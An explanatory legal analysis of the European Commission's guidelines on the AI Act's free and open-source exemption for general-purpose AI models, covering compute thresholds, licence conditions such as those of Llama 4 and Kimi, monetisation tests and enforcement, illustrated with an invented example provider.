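# How the European Commission interprets the AI Act's open-source exemption for general-purpose AI models

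## What the exemption lifts, who can use it and what force the guidance has

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. A separate chapter has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

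Some providers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, under licences that let anyone download, use and change them. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act free some of these providers from three duties. An exempt provider has less documentation to write and maintain, and one outside the EU does not need to appoint a representative inside it. The Act states the conditions for this exemption briefly. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explained how it interprets the conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025.

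In an invented example, a 60-person company outside the EU trains an 8-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments it processes) and puts the weights in a public repository. The licence is permissive, but it has a clause for licensees with over 100 million monthly users and bans weapons use. Downloaders must give an email address, which the company uses for marketing. The company also sells hosted access to the model, and its model card, which describes the model to users, omits the model's limitations. The preliminary checks depend on the model's size, who made it and how it reached the market. The other details bear on the licence, on monetisation and on what the company has made public.

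### Three duties lifted, two kept

The duties at stake are in Article 53(1), points (a) to (d), and Article 54.

| Duty | Article | Provider of a qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | Exempt |
| Give documentation to firms that build the model into AI systems | 53(1)(b) | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Must comply |
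| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | Must comply |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if based outside it | 54 | Exempt |

The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines describes the documentation for authorities as covering the model's architecture, its training process and data, the computing resources used and the energy consumed. The provider gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, on request. The documentation for firms building on the model includes intended tasks, input and output formats, infrastructure needs and the origin of the training data, and the provider must offer it without waiting for a request. The provider must keep both sets up to date throughout the model's life.

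The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from recital 102 of the Act. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that guides interpretation but is not binding.) The first is that openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already been highly transparent. Two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider respected copyright. The example company must therefore still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy, including a way to identify and respect rightholders' reservations against text and data mining.

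Transparency only partly justifies exempting providers of open-source models from the documentation duties. Published weights let an engineer inspect and test a model, but they do not show how much energy its training consumed or how its developer tested it. Transparency is an even weaker reason to lift the duty to appoint a representative, whose job is to give EU authorities a contact within reach. That exemption has to be justified mainly by the benefits to research and growth.

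A company can still lawfully release a model that does not qualify for the exemption, but it owes all five duties instead of two and is in breach if it has fulfilled only those two.

### The checks that come before the licence

A provider first has to know whether its model is general-purpose, because these duties apply only to such models. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no measure of either. As an indicator, the European Commission therefore considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

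For a large language model of the standard dense type, in which every parameter works on every token, the guidelines contain a shortcut:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is an approximation. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works back through the model to correct it. For the example company, the calculation is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about seven times the indicator. The model also generates text, so it is very probably general-purpose.

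The Commission allows exceptions to the indicator in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, but the link to model size is loose. In the Commission's annex, a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes out below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens comes out above it, at 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its consultation, but raised it after concluding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research,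 did not represent the models that the Act should cover.

The company is the provider, rather than the host of the repository, because it trained the model and released it under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidance, a firm that later fine-tunes the model would normally become a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Even then, the firm's documentation would need to cover only the modification.

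Under Article 3, a provider places a model on the market when, as part of its business, it first supplies the model in the EU for others to use or pass on, even if nobody pays. The guidelines include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download among their examples. The AI Act Service Desk, through which the European Commission answers questions about the law, also states in its FAQ that an open-source release can be a placing on the market. Not every release is, because the supply must be commercial, and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research are outside the Act. The example company would struggle to show that either limit applies to it, since it sells access to the same model and gathers marketing contacts from downloads. The company's location makes no difference, because the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market,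 wherever it is based.

Finally, the exemption is not available for models with systemic risk, however open their licence. These are general-purpose models with capabilities or impact at the level of the most advanced models, and Article 51(2) presumes that a model is one of them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example model used about one-fourteenth of that compute, which puts it in the range where the exemption is available. If the company had instead trained a 400-billion-parameter model on the same data, the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would then have to meet all five duties, and also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The reason given in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early Q&A from the European Commission, is that others can more easily circumvent or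 remove safeguards once a model is open, so a provider may need to deal with the risks before release.

With 15 trillion tokens of training data, a dense model crosses the line at about 111 billion parameters. Close to that size the simple formula stops being enough:

- The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens comes out at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, near enough for the margin to matter.
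- For this threshold the provider must count more than the training run itself. If it generated synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, the compute spent on generating it counts too, including the samples it threw away. Compute spent on evaluations, or on training a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned, does not count.
- Many large models are not dense. In a mixture-of-experts model only some of the parameters work on each token, so entering the total number of parameters into the formula overstates the compute.

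To tell whether an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) has lost the exemption, an outsider therefore needs to know more than its advertised size. Without the number of training tokens, the number of parameters active per token and the synthetic data used, the best available estimate may be a range that extends both above and below the threshold.

A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigated risks still has those risks. The full duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If it agrees, it lifts the classification, which then no longer bars the model from the exemption.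 The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on criteria that include capabilities and number of users, though this seems unlikely for an 8-billion-parameter model from a small company.

### The Commission's documents and their legal force

The Commission has explained the exemption in several documents, some more useful than others. The early Q&A, online by March 2025, lists only the two documentation duties as lifted. It omits the duty to appoint a representative, although Article 54(6), which lifts that duty, was already part of the Act. For the meaning of a free and open-source licence, it refers readers to the recitals and to clarification still to come. The AI Office first provided that clarification, in preliminary form, in its consultation paper of 22 April 2025. The Commission took comments until 22 May, showed member states a draft on 30 June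 and issued the guidelines on 18 July. An FAQ summarises the guidelines and lists all three lifted duties.

The Service Desk's FAQ is the later restatement. In the version online in April 2026, the European Commission's answer on open-source models lists the same three duties and three conditions: a licence allowing access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation; public weights, architecture and usage information; and no systemic risk. It refers to Section 4 of the guidelines for more. It adds no new test and doesn't cover clauses about user numbers or compulsory email addresses, so a company with the example's problems will have to work from the guidelines.

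*European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, by the civil-society project CADE, describes an AI Office FAQ that may be the same as the Service Desk's. Both were compiled from questions at AI Pact webinars and from stakeholders, and both cover modified models, open source, energy consumption and serious incidents. But CADE also reports a passage on enforcement after August 2026 that is not in the April text, so the likeliest explanation is that CADE describes an updated version. CADE reports no change to the conditions for the exemption.

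None of these documents binds providers or the Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines matter because the European Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, while still assessing each case on its facts. A provider may act on a more generous reading of Article 53(2), but it should expect the Commission to disagree and may have to defend its position in court. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so following them does not determine a provider's position under other EU laws, such as those on liability. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience, court rulings or changes in the market.

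### Enforcement in late 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures, including recalls, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a 60-person company the maximum is almost certainly €15 million, since the 3% limit is higher only if turnover exceeds €500 million a year. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

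Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a version released in late 2026, even under a new name, can still qualify for the later deadline if an earlier version was on the market before 2 August 2025.

The main legislative change of 2026 left the exemption unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 53 or 54. Its recitals on new transition periods concern high-risk AI systems and the marking of AI-generated content, not general-purpose models. Separately, Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies a maker of high-risk AI systems to agree with that maker in writing what information and technical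 access they will provide. It exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, but the amended text still excludes general-purpose models from that relief. A provider exempt under Article 53(2) could therefore still owe information to a maker of high-risk systems.

The guidelines contain no procedure for applying for the exemption or having it confirmed. A provider decides for itself that it qualifies, and that decision is examined only if someone questions it. The AI Office may do so itself, or a firm that built on the model may complain under Article 89(2) if it did not receive the documentation it expected. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December 2026, Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. He infers from them that it now expects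 providers to have checked their models against the criteria, prepared the documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents such providers, so he sees the process directly but also has an interest in companies appointing representatives.

It is hard to say how soon a small open-source provider would attract attention. Shortly before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. CADE reports that the AI Office intends to try technical dialogue first and use formal powers where that is not enough. Both points suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model will not be an early priority unless someone complains about it. As of early December 2026, no Commission decision granting or refusing the exemption to a particular model was publicly known.

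## Checking the licence

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence gives everyone the right to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Article 53(2) names these four rights but does not define them. The European Commission defines them in paragraphs 76 to 82 of its guidelines. A licence that lacks any of the four is not free and open-source under the Act.

| Right | What the licence must allow | Conditions it may attach |
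|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions | Reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users, if they do not unfairly discriminate (for example, by country of origin) |
| Use | Anyone can use the model, and the provider will not charge for this or restrict it through intellectual property rights | Attribution, and distribution under the same or comparable terms |
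| Modification | Anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions | None listed |
| Distribution | Anyone who has obtained the model can pass it on | Limited conditions, often only crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice |

Both permissive and share-alike open-source licences should meet the exemption's licence condition. Permissive licences let people build closed commercial products from the model, while share-alike licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same or compatible terms. Paragraph 80 of the guidelines allows share-alike terms. They remain allowed even though, under paragraph 82, recipients should be able to release modified versions under different terms, including closed ones, because that paragraph leaves the restrictions allowed by paragraph 80 intact. In *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models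 mean for you?*, the law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines in much the same way.

Paragraph 83 gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction triggered by the number of users, such as having to obtain a further licence above a certain number of monthly active users
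- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

These are only examples, so other restrictions can also disqualify a licence. A ban on using a model's output to train competing models is not on the list, but a licence with such a ban should fail under paragraph 80 because the ban restricts use and is not an attribution or share-alike term. A licence that allows free academic use but charges for commercial use fails on a second ground, because the Commission also treats that arrangement as monetisation.

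### Are any use restrictions allowed?

The guidelines are inconsistent about whether a licence may restrict how a model is used. Paragraph 80 says the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" other than those ensuring attribution and distribution under comparable terms. But paragraph 84 lets licensors add safety-oriented terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be specific, proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular categories of users. A clause against using a model to aim weapons would therefore violate a literal reading of paragraph 80 but could be allowed under paragraph 84.

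The inconsistency arose between April and July 2025. Under the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, a licence could place only two conditions on use, crediting the provider and keeping identical or comparable terms of distribution. The paper had no exception for safety-oriented terms or for verifying users, and it did not list disqualifying restrictions. The Commission added all three to the final text but kept the strict wording on use almost unchanged. In *The EU AI Act* (2024), updated a week after the guidelines came out, the law firm Orrick regards the safety exception as a change in the Commission's position. Orrick includes health among the interests that can justify a restriction, but paragraph 84 does not, so a provider relying on a health risk would have to present it as a matter of public safety or fundamental rights.

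The most sensible reading is that paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80. It deals with the narrower question, it requires only that the licence "generally" permit use for any purpose, and its sentence on safety would have no effect if paragraph 80 were absolute. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published with Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, also treats paragraph 84 as a qualification of the stricter rule, though it says only that such terms "may be permissible". (The guide attributes the general bar on acceptable-use restrictions to paragraph 83. That paragraph does not mention them, and the bar comes from paragraph 80.)

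The exception has a weaker basis in the Act itself. Recital 102 mentions only two conditions that a free and open-source licence may impose, credit and comparable terms of distribution. In April 2025 the AI Office treated those two as exhaustive, so someone challenging a provider's exemption in court could argue that the Commission had no basis for adding a third condition. A checker can therefore record a well-drafted safety clause as probably acceptable to the Commission but legally unsettled. A provider can avoid this uncertainty by leaving use restrictions out of its licence.

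### How real licences fare

The Commission does not name any licences in its section on open source, so applying the test to a real one always takes some inference, though very little for some of the licences below. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, Kimi is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Open RAIL-M is one of a group of "responsible AI" licences that ban certain uses.

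| Licence | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | Pass | Follows from the definitions of the four rights |
| Llama 4 | Fail | Follows from paragraph 83 (user threshold) and, for multimodal models, paragraph 79 (access) |
| Kimi K2 | Probably pass | Inference: a duty to display the model's name is attribution |
| Kimi K3 | Fail | Follows from paragraph 83 (separate licence for a specific commercial use) |
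| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Uncertain | Inference: depends on how each ban fares under paragraph 84 |

**Apache 2.0 and MIT.** The MIT licence lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", provided they keep the copyright and permission notices. Apache 2.0 includes a patent licence, but its redistribution conditions are also mainly about preserving notices and marking changes. According to Hugging Face's guide, both are likely to qualify.

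Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the models. However, a company must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 4's release. This condition is almost identical to the Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold.

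A second problem is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence agreement incorporates. The policy withholds the licence rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* carries a notice that the exclusion applies to that model. Europeans can still use finished products, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that companies based elsewhere can sell products containing these models in the EU. But a European developer cannot obtain the model on the same terms as an American one, which is hard to reconcile with access for "anyone interested". Anyone checking a licence therefore also needs to read the policies it incorporates.

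**Kimi K2 and K3.** These two licences treat licensees above a certain size differently, and the exemption can depend on that difference. For K2, Moonshot AI added one duty to the MIT licence. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface. The company does not have to ask permission or pay. The duty is best seen as attribution, which the Commission accepts, although a display in the interface is more intrusive than a copyright notice in a file. Some doubt remains because paragraph 83 refers generally to restrictions triggered by user numbers and gives additional licensing only as an example.

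Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the release of K3's weights in July 2026. The licence printed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the display duty, with the new name, and adds a stricter term. This term applies to companies that sell access to language models in a way that gives customers meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. The Commission's example of a threshold is based on users rather than revenue, but the clause still disqualifies the licence because it requires a specific kind of business to get a separate commercial licence.

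Moonshot AI nevertheless describes K3 on its website as open source. K3 might be ineligible for the exemption whatever its licence, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and may exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk.

**CreativeML Open RAIL-M**, the licence of the original Stable Diffusion image generator released in 2022, allows free use, modification and redistribution, including commercially, but lists banned uses in an appendix that recipients must pass on to later users. Some of the bans fit paragraph 84 well, such as those on exploiting minors and on fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. The ban on providing medical advice is harder to defend. Because it covers a whole domain, it would bar even a hospital that had tested the model and had doctors check every answer, which the Commission might find disproportionate. The ban on defaming or harassing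 people protects individuals, but its connection to public safety or fundamental rights would need some argument.

Every use restriction has to meet the conditions in paragraph 84, so one overbroad ban could disqualify the whole licence. A long list of restrictions is therefore riskier than a short one. Llama's licence would have the same problem even without its user threshold, because Meta's policy bans spam and fake reviews as well as more dangerous uses. The policy also bars everyone, including certified operators, from using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. That ban is clearly linked to public safety, but it is open to the same objection about proportionality as the ban on medical advice.

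### The example company's licence

Suppose the example company's clause requires any licensee with over 100 million monthly users to negotiate a separate licence. The company's licence fails for the same reason as Llama's, and the lower threshold makes no difference. The Commission's test concerns the terms of the licence, and paragraph 83 has no exception for clauses that rarely apply, so it doesn't matter that few companies have that many users. The company therefore has all five duties, even if it never uses the clause.

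The company could delete the clause, which is safer, or replace it with a duty to display the model's name, as in the Kimi K2 licence. Either change would help only from the date it was made, and would probably not excuse the company for not having written documentation it already owed.

The weapons ban may be acceptable under paragraph 84 if it only prohibits using the model to design, produce or operate weapons, since that restricts an application and the risk to public safety is plain. It would be much harder to justify if it barred defence companies from using the model for anything, including payroll, because it would then target a category of users. The compulsory email address could not count as user verification under paragraph 79, because the company collects it for marketing, and it also raises a problem under the rules on monetisation.

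### The MEPs' letter about Llama

On 10 April 2025, before the Commission published any of these tests, 31 members of the European Parliament asked it to clarify that models with licence restrictions like Llama's, and with undisclosed code and training data, could not count as open source under the Act. The members, one unaffiliated and the rest from five political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025).

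The letter made two claims about Meta's terms, and both were partly wrong by then. The first, that Meta prohibits the use of Llama to train other AI systems, was correct only for models older than Llama 3.1. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) barred licensees from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, and Meta's FAQ confirms that the restriction also applied to Llama 3. Meta dropped it from Llama 3.1 onwards. Under the Llama 4 licence, which took effect five days before the letter, developers can use Llama to train other models and distribute them if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

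The other claim was that Meta forces anyone who builds a highly successful AI system on Llama to negotiate a special licence. In fact, the requirement depends on how many users a company has across all its products, whether or not they involve Llama, when Meta releases the version. A start-up that built on Llama 4 and later grew to 700 million users would not need a new licence for that version, although it might for the next one. A company that was already that large would need Meta's permission before building on Llama 4. Fortune (2023) described the effect of the same clause in the Llama 2 licence more accurately, as a way to lock out Meta's rivals. The letter did not mention the exclusion of EU developers from multimodal models, which would have been a stronger argument to put to the Commission.

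The signatories got most of what they wanted on licensing. The Commission does not mention Meta, but under the guidelines user thresholds disqualify a licence, and a ban on training other models should too. It is unclear how much the letter contributed, because the AI Office published its consultation paper, which had an even stricter rule on use, only 12 days later. The guidelines fell short of the request on other points. They do not require providers to publish their training data to qualify for the exemption, and they allow safety-oriented terms, whereas the signatories described the exemption as meant for systems that anyone can use "without restrictions on user or use case".

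### Should an open-source licence restrict use at all?

A licence that bars use in certain "applications or domains", as paragraph 84 permits, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". The initiative argued against such restrictions in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, written in 2025 about the code of practice, a voluntary set of measures that providers can adopt to show compliance with the Act. Early drafts of the code expected providers to have acceptable-use policies and prohibit certain uses. The initiative objected that open-source developers could not do this without giving up the freedom of use that defines open source, and that the restrictions would not work because users could remove or ignore them.

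In a discussion of that article, the Open Source Initiative's EU policy analyst, who had helped create the Act's open-source exemption while working for the EU, added that copying restrictions that already exist in law into everyone's licence makes little sense. The analyst considered use policies reasonable for a hosted service but practically unenforceable when people run the model on their own machines. OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) likewise described the draft requirements as impossible for free software projects to implement. The third draft removed the problem.

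These objections predate paragraph 84 and are weaker against it, because the draft code would have required use restrictions, while the guidelines only permit them. A developer who releases a model under the MIT licence is therefore unaffected. The remaining objection is to the label, since a model whose licence the Open Source Initiative would reject can now qualify for a legal benefit reserved for "free and open-source" releases. This makes openwashing (presenting a restricted model as open source) somewhat easier.

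In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues defended responsible-AI licences on the grounds that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce and a licence can turn them into conditions with legal force. Meta describes the Llama terms in its FAQ as a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. This description is more cautious than Mark Zuckerberg's in 2023, when he promoted Llama 2 as open source. Preventing misuse is a reason for the use policy, but it does not explain why a company with 700 million users should need Meta's permission when a smaller one does not.

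The Open Source Initiative is right that use restrictions are hard to enforce against anonymous or malicious users. Meta states that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it, so it would normally learn of a breach only if someone reported it or the results became public. But a ban may well keep an established company out of a prohibited market, because such a company has lawyers who read licences and a reputation to lose. Use restrictions are therefore likely to have most effect on the companies that are easiest to regulate by other means. They also burden careful users, since a company that combines several models has to check its product against a different list of banned uses for each one.

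## Checking whether the model is monetised

Even when a licence grants all four rights, the provider loses the exemption and must meet all five duties if it earns from the model in ways that the European Commission counts as monetisation. The provider can still sell services, because the test is broadly whether people can obtain and use the model without paying or handing over personal data.

### What counts as monetisation

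Charging a price for the model is the simplest case. In paragraph 86 of the guidelines, the European Commission lists four other arrangements that count:

- dual licensing, or something comparable, that makes academic use free but charges for commercial use or use above a certain scale
- paid support or other services that are inseparable from the model or its security, and without which it would not work or be accessible
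- an obligation to buy support, training and maintenance in order to get access
- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, where users must pay or see paid advertising.

The second and third items overlap. Weights that run only with a paid activation service would fall under the second, and weights that only customers with a support contract can download would fall under the third.

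Optional services do not count as monetisation. Under paragraph 88, a provider can sell support, plug-ins, update systems and premium versions with advanced features, provided that nobody has to buy them and the model itself remains free and open. Selling faster security updates should be acceptable, because the model still works without them.

If people must provide personal data to access, use, modify or redistribute the model, the Commission treats this the same way as monetisation (paragraph 87). The only exception is for processing that is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial or financial gain.

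Finally, under paragraph 89, transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation. The paragraph gives no size limits, but the EU's standard definition, in Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC, is a business with fewer than 10 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €2 million. Both parties must be that small, so the 60-person example company cannot use this exception.

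Even a five-person company may gain little from the microenterprise carve-out. Larger firms can also obtain a publicly released model, and paragraph 89 does not explain what happens if some paying customers are microenterprises and others are not. The exemption applies to the provider of a model rather than to individual sales, so a cautious provider should assume that it could lose the exemption by requiring even one larger customer to pay. The carve-out also does not relax the licence test, under which anyone must be able to obtain the model without payment.

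### A condition that appears only in a recital

The condition that the model must not be monetised comes from Recital 103 of the EU AI Act, under which AI components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not mention monetisation.

The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. It added in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, and in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to their wording. The Commission can therefore use recital 103 to explain the wording of Article 53(2), but not to add a condition to it.

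The AI Office stayed closer to that limit in its consultation paper, which presented the absence of payment as part of the meaning of "free and open-source", a phrase in the article. The guidelines instead put lack of monetisation under its own heading, alongside the licence and the publication of weights, so it looks more like an extra condition. A provider could argue in court that "free" software traditionally means software that people are free to use and change, whatever its developer earns. The Commission could reply that recital 103 was written for precisely these exceptions and does not contradict the article.

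This dispute would not affect most of the arrangements in paragraph 86. A licence that requires payment for commercial use fails the licence test anyway, a compulsory purchase is incompatible with free access, and a model available only on its provider's platform does not have public weights. The rule on personal data depends much more on the recital, since a company can publish its weights under the MIT licence and still require users to fill in a registration form before downloading them. Even then, the Commission could argue that the form restricts access.

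Lawyers do not seem to have discussed the point much. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the consultation paper with the final text, does not raise it. Neither do Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* or Slaughter and May's note, which concentrates on licences. Hugging Face's guide mentions that recitals are not binding, but only when discussing a different recital. It attributes the monetisation condition to both Article 53(2) and the guidelines, although the article does not contain it.

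### How the wording changed

The test became more lenient on paid services between April and July 2025, and changed in both directions on personal data.

| | Recital 103 | Consultation paper | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Counts | Counts, for the model or associated services | Counts, for access, use, modification or distribution |
| Support and other services | Count if related to the model | Count | Count only if compulsory or needed for the model to work or be accessible |
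| Platforms | Services provided through a software platform count | Not mentioned separately | Exclusive hosting counts if users pay or see advertising |
| Personal data | Use counts unless solely to improve security, compatibility or interoperability | Same exception, for data collected from use of the model or accompanying services | Compulsory processing counts unless solely for security and without gain |
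| Transactions between microenterprises | Excepted | Excepted from the rules on services and data | Excepted from the whole monetisation test |
| Release through an open repository | Not monetisation in itself | Not monetisation in itself | Not mentioned in this test |

A company that gives away its model's weights and earns its income from support contracts keeps the exemption under the guidelines, but would have lost it under the consultation paper. A large cloud company that releases a model and sells hosting for it also keeps the exemption. Firms that build on these models are worse off because the Act no longer entitles them to documentation from the providers.

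This part of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with the recital, which counts technical support and other services as monetisation without distinguishing optional services from required ones. A firm seeking documentation could argue that the Commission has read the exemption too generously, but it would face the same difficulty as a provider challenging the condition, because the recital is not itself a rule.

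A good practical argument supports the lenient reading. The Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Hugging Face points out that under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, open-source software should not count as commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. It suggests that the AI Act may be read similarly. If so, many providers that earn nothing would be outside the Act and not need the exemption. Denying the exemption to everyone who sells a related service would then leave few providers to benefit from it. The argument is not conclusive, because the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, and free supply can be commercial under the AI Act itself.

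The guidelines removed compatibility and interoperability from the list of acceptable purposes for processing personal data. A provider that requires users to register so that it can diagnose crashes on certain hardware could justify this under the consultation paper but no longer can. The new wording also covers compulsory collection of data that the provider never uses, whereas the earlier texts referred to the data's use.

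The guidelines are more lenient than the consultation paper about data that people do not have to provide. The consultation paper covered personal data collected from use of the model "or the accompanying services". A company that used conversations from its hosted chatbot to improve its products would have been monetising the model, even if anyone could download the weights. Under the guidelines, it probably isn't monetising the model, because people can run it themselves without giving the company any data. This benefits providers with popular hosted services. Their users have to rely on data protection law, which applies in either case.

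The wording of the microenterprise carve-out is broader than in April, when it covered only services and personal data. It now also covers sales, but this has little effect because the licence must still allow free access.

The final definition of monetisation is clearer than the one in the consultation paper. It is stricter about the purposes for which a provider can collect data, but less strict for companies that sell optional support. Orrick's description of the final text as more detailed and practical is therefore safer than Bird & Bird's description of the definition as "much stricter and clearer".

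### Five business models

| Business model | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights plus a paid API (access to a hosted copy through software) | Pass | The paid service is optional |
| Free weights for a small model, closed weights for a larger one | The small model passes; the large one does not qualify | Paid premium versions are allowed, but closed weights are not public |
| Free academic use, paid commercial use | Fail | Listed as monetisation, and the licence also fails |
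| Free chatbot with advertisements and no downloadable weights | Fail | Exclusive hosting with advertising, and the weights are not public |
| Download that requires contact details | Fail, unless the details serve only security | Treated in the same way as monetisation |

The example company's hosted access does not count as monetising the model, because anyone can download the same model and run it elsewhere. The model would count as monetised if the company supplied something needed to run the downloaded weights, such as the tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens), only to paying customers.

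If a company trains a small open model and a large closed one separately, they are two models, and the company owes all five duties for the closed one. The position is less clear if the premium version is a fine-tuned copy of the open model, because the Commission treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. Under paragraph 88, selling the premium version does not count as monetising the open one. But the paragraph does not extend the exemption to a version whose weights are secret, so the company would be wise to prepare documentation for that version.

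The table simplifies dual licensing. In a common form, a developer releases software to everyone, including businesses, under a share-alike licence and sells a separate licence to companies that want to keep their modified versions closed. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists dual-licensed models as monetised without qualification. But paragraph 86 of the Commission's guidelines refers to dual licensing or "a comparable approach that allows free academic use" while charging businesses. The more natural reading is that the words after "that" describe both arrangements. On that reading, the share-alike form does not count as monetised, because a business can use the model commercially without paying. The Commission has not settled the point, so a company relying on this form of dual licensing takes some risk.

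Paragraph 86 applies to chatbots only if the model is offered "exclusively" on a monetised platform. Advertisements on a company's own chatbot therefore do not disqualify a model if the company also puts the weights in a public repository. Bird & Bird's summary is too broad because it covers any model offered on a platform that is itself monetised, for example through advertising.

### Contact details and user verification

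The example company requires downloaders to give an email address for marketing, so it fails the monetisation test even if it removes the user threshold from its licence. Paragraph 87 applies only when people must provide the data to get access, so the company could fix this by letting people download the model without an address and inviting them to join a mailing list.

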